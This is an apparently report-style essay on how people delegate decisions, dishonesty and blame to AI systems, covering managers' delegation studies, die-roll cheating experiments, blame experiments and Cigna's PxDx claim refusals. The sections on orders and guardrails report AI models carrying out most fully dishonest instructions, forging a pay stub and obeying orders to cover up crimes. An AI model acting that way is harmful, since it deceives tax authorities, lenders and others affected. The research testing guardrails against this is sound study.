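In one of the studies, 302 managers imagined routine communication with their teams, such as schedule updates and project timelines, and said how much of it they would delegate. They would use a human executive assistant 49% of the time and an AI assistant 41% of the time. This gap is modest, but it is in the opposite direction from the one in the charity experiments. The managers thought that using an AI would show less care for their staff, which helped to explain the gap. They did not expect to have significantly less control with an AI than with a human assistant.

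Concern about seeming uncaring also came up in the other studies. When the researchers asked 206 managers about using an AI to collect feedback from staff, 53% gave the inability to show care as a reason against it. In another study, 1,199 adults imagined managing a team of twenty and saw an AI's reply to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Those who saw a warm reply would use the assistant 32% of the time, and those who saw a cold one 22%. Some of the reluctance may therefore fade as AI systems write more considerate messages, although even participants who saw the warm reply wanted to handle most communication themselves.

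The last study came closest to a real decision. The researchers told 599 managers that they would lead a team in an online task, and asked them to choose, for each topic, whether they or an automated assistant would call each team member. The managers learned only afterwards that there was no team. They chose the assistant for 71% of operational topics, such as setting deadlines, and for 31% of sensitive ones, which were bullying, verbal aggression and mistreatment because of someone's identity.

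The study did not test whether managers want a machine to deliver bad news, because on every topic the leader was asking team members for feedback. A leader who asks about bullying is offering help, and can show concern by asking in person. Dismissing someone harms them, and a manager who sees little chance of seeming caring may prefer to stay away, as some employees did in Clair and Dufresne's research. The four studies do not establish whether a manager's wish to show care outweighs the wish to avoid a dismissal meeting.

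Leaders also used the machine to ask about nearly a third of the sensitive topics. This isn't necessarily callous, since Raveendhran and colleagues cite evidence that people can be more willing to disclose things to a machine.

### Why the results might differ

The studies may disagree partly because they measure delegation differently. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies examine intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than observed reliance on AI in consequential decisions. The layoff scenario and three of the four studies of managers fall into the first group, while the charity and dictator experiments involved real money. Real stakes made people in the charity experiment somewhat more likely to use the AI, so studies of intentions might underestimate its appeal. But measurement can't explain all of the disagreement, because managers still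 kept most of the sensitive topics for themselves when they believed the choice was real.

A more promising explanation is that people feel differently about deciding and communicating. In the charity experiments the AI only made a choice, and nobody had to face the children. The managers were deciding whether to let an AI talk to their staff, which is where an employee would notice a lack of care. If this is right, managers may readily let software choose whom to lay off but still want to deliver the news themselves. The dictator game fits this explanation less well, because ChatGPT dealt with the recipient and a third of players were glad to let it. The explanation is untested, because none of these experiments let the same people choose between delegating the decision and delegating the conversation.

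Whether other people will know about the AI could also matter. In two of their studies, Raveendhran and colleagues told participants that employees would know they were dealing with an assistant. In the charity experiments, the people affected by the choice would not find out. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues tested this directly in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024). In their main experiment, 2,905 people played economic games in pairs, and in some versions one player could leave decisions to ChatGPT. Players did so 38% of the time when their partner could respond to the use of AI, and 42% when it was hidden.

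Secrecy therefore made only a small difference, and even that may reflect self-interest rather than embarrassment, because people played less cooperatively when they knew they were facing ChatGPT, and expected payoffs fell by 6%. The players were strangers, however, and an employee who learns that the boss used a machine instead can resent it for years. Raveendhran and colleagues leave the effect of disclosure on leaders to future research.

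Managers may also behave differently with people they know. The bank research found that layoffs are harder on those who are close to the victims. That closeness could make a manager feel obliged to do the job in person, or more eager to escape it. It is unlikely to explain all of the reluctance to delegate, because the leaders in the online task had never met their supposed team and still wanted to be the ones to talk to its members about bullying. None of these studies compared how managers act with their own staff and with strangers.

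The results may also depend on which human people could choose instead of the AI. In the charity experiments, it was a random participant with no special qualification to decide. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge this, though they think expertise matters less in a dilemma with no clear right answer. The managers could use an executive assistant who knew their schedule and was trained in communicating with their team. People might prefer an AI to a stranger but a trusted colleague to an AI, in which case the two sets of results would not conflict. For an executive planning layoffs, the alternative to an AI would usually be a consultant or a human resources officer, and none of these experiments offered that choice.

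## How giving orders through a machine changes conduct

People may also behave differently when they delegate a decision than when they act themselves. Economists measured this with human agents long before anyone tried it with AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

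A principal can get a selfish split without asking for one by hiring an agent who shares little, then hiring the same agent again. Software adds more ways to get a result without asking for it, because people can instruct a machine in ways that would be odd with a human assistant, such as turning a dial.

### Rules, examples and goals

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the experiments used a standard honesty test in which a participant watches a die roll, reports the number, and earns one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which earned 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging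 and deceptive sales practices.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or have a machine report them. Those with a machine got one of three ways to instruct it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
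| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could use a machine did so, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and they were honest at nearly the same rates as in the first. The first experiment is better evidence that delegation causes the cheating, because its participants could not choose whether to use a machine. People who would have cheated anyway therefore could not have been more likely to delegate.

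The researchers had not expected honesty to drop to 75% among people who wrote rules. Telling a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two spells out the lie as clearly as telling it oneself. Yet honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people had a machine report for them, and by about another 60 when they set a goal instead of rules.

The scoring might exaggerate how much people cheated when they set a goal. Only the setting at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so a participant who left the dial near the middle counted as a partial cheat, perhaps without having decided to cheat. But Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported numbers, and their main findings held. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the people who set a goal cheated as much as possible.

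### Why a goal gives more cover than a rule

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, explains the difference by comparing two ways of evading tax. One person tells an accountant exactly how to lie on the form. Another says "minimize my tax burden" and ignores how it is done. The second person has plausible deniability, even if someone checks the records later. Rahwan points out that no one can tell from a log of the instruction "maximize my profit" whether the user had an innocent goal or wanted the machine to cheat. A log of the rule about twos and sixes would leave little doubt about the user's intent.

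Giving a machine a goal might also help people deceive themselves, since they don't know exactly what the machine will do. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested this by giving 788 people the same kind of dial. Half of them could see a table of what the machine would report at each setting. They tried about seven settings on average, and the table improved their predictions of what the machine would do, but it did not make them more honest.

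Participants asked for less cheating when the dial's labels named it openly. When the dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating", 30% chose the fully honest setting, compared with 11% when it ran from "accuracy" to "profit". The share who asked for the most cheating fell from 31% to 20%. People were therefore willing to inflate their reports knowingly, as long as they could call it making a profit. Even with the blunter labels, most people chose some degree of cheating, whereas nearly everyone in the die-roll experiments was honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that plain wording removes only part of the excuse that delegating provides.

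There is surprisingly little evidence that feeling less responsible is what makes people behave worse when they act through a machine. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions and found no clear pattern. In the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, people reported little guilt in any condition.

Kirchkamp and Strobel measured felt responsibility more directly in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), a study of 399 participants in Jena, Germany. A player could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or give each of them €10. Some players decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second player, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second player's choice, picking the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions.

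Players then rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person gave ratings about 14 points lower than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer gave ratings about 2 points lower than those who shared it with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guilt and the frequency of selfish choices did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

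The computer still seems to have reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as a human partner did. But either partner could block the unequal split, so players who shared the decision had less control over the outcome and may have been right to feel less responsible. A person who sets a dial alone doesn't have that reason to feel less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel also note that their computer was fully transparent, and they leave less predictable machines to future research.

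The finding also changed between the conference abstract by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), which reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, and the journal article by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), which reports none. By contrast, Tontrup and Sprigman found a link between holding ChatGPT responsible and using it, though the belief may have been an excuse for using it as much as a cause. The evidence that people cheat more through a machine is much stronger than the evidence that they feel less responsible when they do.

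### Orders in plain language, and who obeys them

People can also instruct a chatbot in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague, so researchers can compare what they ask of each. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write die-roll instructions for both a human and a machine. Participants said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as when people wrote rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%. Some instructions only hinted at cheating. One participant, quoted by Scientific American, left the choice to the agent but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

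The participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. A further experiment found a small but statistically significant difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85%.

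The larger difference was in how human and AI agents responded to their orders. Another 975 people acted as agents in the die-roll task and could earn a bonus by following their instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents did so, compared with 93% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The wording of the instructions cannot explain this gap, because the results were similar when the researchers swapped the instructions written for humans with those written for machines.

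When told to declare no income, human agents and GPT-4 each declared all of it in 35% of cases. But 39% of the human agents declared part of it, which GPT-4 almost never did. Many people who disliked the order seem to have carried out a milder version of it, much as a manager sent to dismiss someone might soften the terms.

A principal can also get around a reluctant agent by choosing a different one. Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, as the experiments by Hamman and colleagues might suggest. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

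### Can warnings stop the machine?

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning, or *guardrail*, would stop AI models from cheating. They wrote a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each one either in the standing instructions a developer gives the model or at the end of the user's message.

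Without a warning, Meta's Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the fully dishonest orders, while GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%. GPT-4 mostly reported honestly when given any of the warnings, in either position. The three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the researchers put the outright ban at the end of the user's message. That ban also worked best in the tax task, where the models were less obedient to begin with.

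Rahwan told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that this guardrail would not work in practice, because a user who intends to cheat is unlikely to add a ban on cheating. But a company could add the ban automatically, as the researchers did. A harder problem is that the ban has to name the misconduct, so an employer would have to think of every improper way to meet a target and prohibit each one. Employers who set vague goals have usually not done this.

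All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones. No one seems to have published a repeat of the die-roll experiment on models from 2026. In the closest test, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 15 current models to raise the income on a pay stub from $3,250 to $5,850 (*How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?*). The models tried to make the change in 14% of trials when the user mentioned applying for a loan, 33% when the user gave no reason, and 66% when the user described the change as fixing a printing error.

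The models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused all ten requests that mentioned a loan but tried to make the change in all ten that gave no reason. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Opus never tried to make it. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) found a similar spread among slightly older models when a fictional chief executive ordered them to help cover up crimes for the company's profit. GPT-5.2 refused every time, while Z.ai's GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, always obeyed.

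Current models therefore seem considerably more likely than 2024 models to refuse an openly dishonest order, but users can still get many of them to act by leaving out the dishonest part. The pay-stub test is only modest evidence of this, because some requests to correct a pay stub are legitimate and the file was labelled as a test document. One model gave that label as its reason for going ahead. The authors are also affiliated with two companies that work on detecting fakes.

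### "Cut costs by 5%"

An executive planning a layoff can likewise set a goal or write a rule. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people spends $60 million a year on pay, and its chief executive tells an AI system to cut that by 5%. The system could save the $3 million by selecting fifty people on average pay, or thirty who earn $100,000 each. The thirty would probably be older than the rest, because pay tends to rise with seniority. The system might also select people on long-term sick leave, since the firm is already managing without them. The chief executive could truthfully deny having asked for any of this.

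A written selection rule might instead tell the system to choose, within each department, the people who completed the least work per hour, leaving out time spent on leave or training others. A chief executive who wanted to use the layoff to get rid of people on sick leave would have to put that in the rule, where a colleague or a court could read it. The die-roll results suggest that fewer people would write such a rule, although about a quarter of participants cheated even when they had to write the rules themselves.

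The effects of explicit rules can still be hard to see. The ticket count that put the support technician on the list doesn't mention illness, but anyone who was off sick for four months of the year would score badly. Showing the chief executive a preview of the names might not help much either, judging by how little the table of settings changed behaviour in the experiment by Engelmann and colleagues. A line above the names stating that nine of the thirty are on medical leave might help more, because it describes the choice in words that are hard to misunderstand. Nobody appears to have tested this with layoffs.

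A layoff also differs from the die-roll task in a more basic way. In the task, the right answer is obvious and participants earn more by cheating. A department head who has to carry out a layoff she argued against gains nothing from it, and no list of names is the correct one. She has no dishonesty to hide, but she may want distance because the layoff is painful. The experiments don't show whether people in her position would dismiss more staff, or choose them less carefully, if they could set a goal for a machine. The compliance results don't transfer directly either, because carrying out a lawful layoff isn't comparable to falsifying a tax return.

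The experiments are more relevant where an organisation profits by breaking its own rules. An insurer can set a savings target that it can meet only by refusing valid claims, and an employer can use a restructuring to remove someone who complained about safety. In both cases, somebody benefits, could know that the result is wrong, and can cause it without ordering it. The experiments are somewhat less relevant to a manager whose bonus depends on the savings from a layoff.

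A vague goal can also do harm when nobody is trying to avoid blame. If a human resources officer asked whether to start job cuts with the people on sick leave, the chief executive might well say no, but an AI system that can meet its target without asking gives the chief executive no chance to refuse.

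## Who gets blamed when an AI was involved

A chief executive who gives a machine a vague goal can deny having asked for the result, but the denial protects her only if other people accept it. The employees who lose their jobs, and anyone watching, may treat the machine as an excuse, ignore it, or think worse of her for hiding behind it. Experimenters have measured such reactions by letting people fine one another or by asking them to divide responsibility on a scale. On the whole, a machine takes some blame off the person who used it, but seldom more than a human go-between would, and often less. (Legal liability follows its own rules.)

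### Passing the choice to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a dictator, a possible delegate and two recipients. A fair split gave each player 5 points, while an unfair split gave the dictator and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The dictator could choose the split or require the delegate to choose it. A randomly drawn recipient could then spend 1 point to deduct up to 7 points in total from the other players, in any combination.

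Recipients took an average of 4.27 points from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves. When the dictator delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, recipients took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. Yet the dictator made the same profit before punishment in both cases, and a dictator who delegated could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it directly.

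Dictators seem to have expected this. When recipients could punish, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with 17% when recipients could not. Delegating also earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with less than 5 for choosing either split themselves. In a version with ten rounds, recipients continued to spare dictators who delegated, and the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

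Recipients were almost as forgiving when dictators could get the unfair split only by delegating, and took 1.53 points from them. An executive who can't openly order the dismissal of everyone on sick leave is in a similar position.

To explain these results, Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people hold each player responsible in proportion to how much that player's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In the main version, 39% of groups had the unfair split. Once a dictator had delegated, the probability was 40%, and once the delegate had chosen the unfair split, it was 100%. If recipients guessed these figures correctly, the dictator added 1 percentage point and the delegate 60, so nearly all the responsibility would fall on the delegate. Recipients were harsher on dictators than this measure implies, but it still predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal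 outcomes or bad intentions. On this reasoning, an executive avoids less blame by delegating to someone with a reputation for ruthlessness, or by buying software that everyone knows refuses most claims, because that choice already makes the harm likely.

Some firms openly sell protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a company that advertised interim executives as people who could make the unpopular decisions and move on, leaving the permanent leadership "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

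Acting through an intermediary can reduce punishment even when the intermediary has no real choice. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), one player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who could not refuse. An observer could then reduce the first player's earnings. Selling the right for $10 left nothing to share, so the poorer player was certain to get nothing. Observers still took less on average from first players who did this ($4.30) than from those who kept the $10 themselves ($5.22).

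In a variant that involved taking money rather than keeping it, using a third party made no reliable difference. Coffman also found weak evidence that players who had sold the right themselves were more lenient towards others who did. For the same reason, a board whose members have all hired consultants to recommend cuts might be lenient towards someone else who does.

### Passing it to a machine

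Bartling and Fischbacher also let some dictators leave the choice to a computerised die, which nobody could sensibly punish. The die had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split, the same rate as human delegates. When it did, recipients took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the dictator's punishment by about a third, while delegating to a human reduced it by about two thirds.

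When the dictator delegated to a person, the punishment mostly moved from the dictator to the delegate. Together they lost 5.27 points, about as much as when the dictator chose the unfair split directly (5.02). When a die decided, the dictator and the passive second player together lost 3.66 points, compared with 4.99 for a direct choice, so the total punishment was more than a quarter lower. An organisation that leaves harmful decisions to software might similarly face less blame in total. But a die is only a rough stand-in for AI, because everyone knew its odds and nobody could have used it believing it would choose better than a person.

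*Hiding Behind Machines* describes an experiment with an actual algorithm. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl gave 149 people at a German university ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. The delegate was either a fellow participant or an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The person affected could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

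On average, people gave the chooser money even when a wrong answer had cost them the bonus, so less punishment here means a larger gift. After a wrong answer, they gave €1.30 to choosers who had relied on the algorithm and €0.85 to those who had relied on their own work. When the delegate was a person, they gave €0.83 to choosers who had delegated and €0.73 to those who had relied on their own work, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

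This suggests that a machine gives more cover than a person does, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared delegating with doing the work oneself separately for each kind of delegate, but did not test whether delegating helped more with the algorithm. Judging by the published figures, that difference could also be due to chance (*p* is roughly 0.2). People who relied on the algorithm also received slightly more after a right answer, though not significantly, so recipients may simply have approved of using it.

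A human delegate may have given so little protection because the affected person could not punish the delegate instead, and because nobody gained from the mistake. Participants delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers, and they were not significantly more likely to use the algorithm (56%) than a person (46%), which suggests they were not trying to avoid blame.

An AI may also give advice and leave the decision to a person. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied this case with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon offset scheme. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish decision-makers, who lost three points for each point spent.

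These evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on selfish decision-makers who received no advice, 4.34 on those who followed selfish advice, and 6.12 on those who ignored advice to be generous. An executive who overrides a system's milder recommendation may therefore attract extra blame if the override becomes known. It made no difference who gave the advice. Evaluators spent 4.33 points when the selfish advice came from the AI and 4.35 when it came from a person, and the study was large enough that a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

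Evaluators held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), their ratings averaged 35.74 for the AI and 37.79 for the human adviser when the decision-maker followed selfish advice. The source of the advice accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.002). Receiving selfish advice had a larger effect on punishment (partial eta squared = 0.022). Leib and colleagues did not let them punish the adviser, so the study does not show whether evaluators would rather have fined a human adviser than the person who took the advice.

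| What the decider did | Punishment for acting alone | Punishment with the go-between | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the choice to a person | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 69% |
| Left the choice to a die | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 36% |
| Followed selfish advice from an AI | 5.41 points | 4.33 points | 20% |
| Followed selfish advice from a person | 5.41 points | 4.35 points | 20% |
| Sold the right to an intermediary with nothing left to share | $5.22 | $4.30 | 18% |

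The stakes and the cost of punishing varied between these experiments, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, blame on the decider fell by far the most when another person had made a free choice.

### The person who works beside the machine

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, examined whom people blame when a person and an AI handle a case together and nobody can tell which of them caused a mistake. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a pair who processed bank loan applications, either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An investigation found the pair responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending customers more than they could repay. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

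In every study, participants held the human employee more responsible when the employee's partner was an AI rather than a human. In the first study, those who imagined being the employee gave themselves 48 points of responsibility with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. In the second, participants read about an employee instead. When the pair had falsified customers' financial information, participants gave the employee about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. The gap was almost as large for a filing error that only made colleagues work overtime. Across the studies, the differences ranged from about 0.25 to 0.7 standard deviations.

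Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to *perceived autonomy*, meaning how free each member of the team seems to choose its own actions. People blame someone less for following orders, and they see an AI as tied to its instructions and its limited role. The human partner then looks like the one who could have questioned the result. In the second study, participants' ratings of autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference. The degree to which participants saw the AI as having a mind did not explain the effect. But the researchers did not preregister the studies, and they measured autonomy rather than varying it, so participants might have rated the human as freer because they had already blamed that person.

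These studies always compare working with an AI to working with a second human, never to working alone. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, earlier research by Shank and colleagues found that people who monitor an AI are blamed less than people who work without one. A loan officer who shares a mistake with an AI may therefore be blamed less than if she had made it alone, but more than if she had shared it with a colleague.

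Managers may judge themselves in a similar way. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers considered using sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility for a possible ethical breach when an algorithm had recommended it than when the human resources department had. The article suggests that a manager can assume human resources specialists had a good reason for their recommendation, but cannot share responsibility with an algorithm in the same way.

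People can still be easier on themselves than on others. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked Americans to judge a decision to keep $8 and give away $2 after an AI adviser had called this split ethical. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the decision −11.6 when they imagined making it themselves and −20.8 when someone else made it. When the AI had called the split unethical, they were harsher on themselves (−18.2) than on the other person (−12.9). In another of their studies, about a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, people rated the car as more capable of things like sensing its surroundings when they imagined owning it than when it belonged to someone else.

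Dong and Bocian conclude that people hold AI more responsible when they themselves did wrong than when someone else did. They inferred this from the ratings of the car and the effect of the AI's approval, without asking directly how much responsibility the AI bore. Nyilasy and colleagues asked this directly in their fourth study. People assigned an AI partner 44 points when they imagined being the employee and 36 when the employee was someone else, called Jo. For a human partner, the figures were 55 and 45. People apparently shift blame away from themselves about as much with an AI partner as with a human one. A manager may therefore sincerely think the AI was at fault while the people she dismissed disagree.

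The two advice experiments disagree on whether people judge someone else more harshly for following an AI's approval or for defying its disapproval. Dong and Bocian's participants were harsher on following, while evaluators in the experiment by Leib and colleagues were harsher on defying. The experiment by Leib and colleagues is better evidence because its evaluators judged real choices and paid to punish them.

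### Moral crumple zones

Most people seem unwilling to accept that nobody is responsible when an AI causes harm. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people in all three countries held humans responsible for harm caused by AI systems under their supervision. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term *retribution gap* for cases where people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it. They may then choose an unsuitable target. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

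*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who works with a complex automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, whether or not anyone intended this. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of Elish's argument by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

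The nearest operator is often a junior employee with little control. At an insurer, it might be a clerk who has one minute to confirm each refusal the software proposes. If her name is on the refusal letter, an angry patient can find her much more easily than the executive who set the savings target.

Elish's cases show that such people can be blamed, but not how often this happens. The bank studies support part of the argument, since the human working with the machine received extra blame. They cannot show whether this person shields anyone higher up, because participants could only divide responsibility between the two members of the team.

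The AI itself can also become the scapegoat. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people blamed an AI more for moral wrongs when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. A firm that introduces its software as an "AI employee" might encourage people to see it that way, and its own managers might come to do so too.

### Who would take the blame for fifty layoffs

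Suppose the directors of the firm that cut fifty jobs let an AI system pick the names and announced the list themselves. The die experiment suggests that employees would blame them somewhat less than if they had picked the names, but that most of the blame would stay with them because no other person had made a choice. If the system only gave advice, the directors could expect a smaller reduction in blame, and they might look worse if a leaked record showed that it had recommended fewer cuts.

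The directors would be much better protected if they gave the decision to the human resources director and had her work with the system. Employees would then see another person who apparently had a free choice, as the delegates in Bartling and Fischbacher's game did. She might also attract more blame than if she had shared the work with a colleague, because people would see the software as less free to choose than she was. Employees would see her signature and might not know that she could not properly check the fifty names. No experiment has combined an executive, a human approver and an AI, so it is uncertain how far these two effects would add up.

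Sending someone else to deliver the news could backfire. Garofalo's *Shifting Blame* reports an experiment in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told recipients how much money they would get. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Spokespeople were more likely to express regret, while decision-makers were more likely to explain why the split was necessary. Recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. Directors could provoke the same reaction if they send employees a sympathetic message, drafted by a chatbot, that doesn't explain the decision.

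## The person who signs off on the machine's output

When a human resources director signs a list of fifty names produced by an AI system, she takes on blame for a choice she could not properly check. Organisations often present such a signature as the safeguard in an automated process. The *reviewer*, who must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect, gives everyone else somebody to question. But a reviewer can justify a decision only after examining it, and requiring a signature doesn't ensure that the reviewer has done so.

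A reviewer needs enough time and the right information to spot a mistake. They also need the authority to reject the machine's output and some confidence that doing so won't count against them. According to former employees, one American health insurer had its doctors sign denials with almost none of these things.

### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a bill did not match the list, the software marked it for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

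Former employees said that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of the doctors told ProPublica. Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which at that speed would have taken her roughly one working week.

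One of her refusals went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna wrote that it had not been medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so it could expect most of the mistaken refusals its doctors signed to go unchallenged.

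The doctors also had reason to work quickly. Every month, Cigna sent them a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A doctor who stopped to open files would have had a noticeably lower count, though ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished anyone for being slow.

Other people had made the real decision earlier, when they chose what to put on the list. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a nerve damage test that the company was then paying for without review. They estimated in a presentation that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Those officials had weighed the harm against the savings and could have explained their reasons, but a patient who was refused would have seen only the name of the doctor who signed the refusal.

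Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. But Alan Muney, the doctor and former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx refusals. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

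PxDx compares codes with a list, which is not AI in the usual modern sense. Cigna (2025) even denied that it is an "algorithm" in its formal answer to a lawsuit. But a more capable system would not have helped the doctors check its output if they still had 1.2 seconds and no patient file.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that PxDx broke this promise. Cigna submitted evidence that three of the six named plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to rebut it. The judge ruled in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that those three could not sue over the system.

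According to Cigna, the order also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. However, Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let other plaintiffs pursue claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to run a plan in its members' interest), given Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The surviving case is therefore mainly about how Cigna made its decisions, and less about whether each refusal was correct.

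By August 2026, the two sides had nearly finished exchanging documents, including almost 2.1 million pages from Cigna. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply for permission to represent everyone affected, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027. When they filed the stipulation, the California court had not yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

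### What careful review would cost

Two simple formulas show why organisations are tempted to settle for a quick signature:

errors passed = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

reviewer hours = cases × minutes per case ÷ 60

Suppose an insurer's software proposes 10,000 refusals a month, and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. One experiment gives a rough idea of how many of the 500 a reviewer would catch, though the true share is hard to know. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers 20 minutes to check five documents containing planted errors. In a March draft of the study, managers told that they had used an AI tool to write the documents caught about 41% of the errors. The other two detection rates in this table are guesses.

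| Time per case | Reviewer hours per month | Share of errors caught | Wrong refusals sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3 | 0% | 500 |
| 4 minutes | 667 | 41% | 295 |
| 15 minutes | 2,500 | 80% | 100 |

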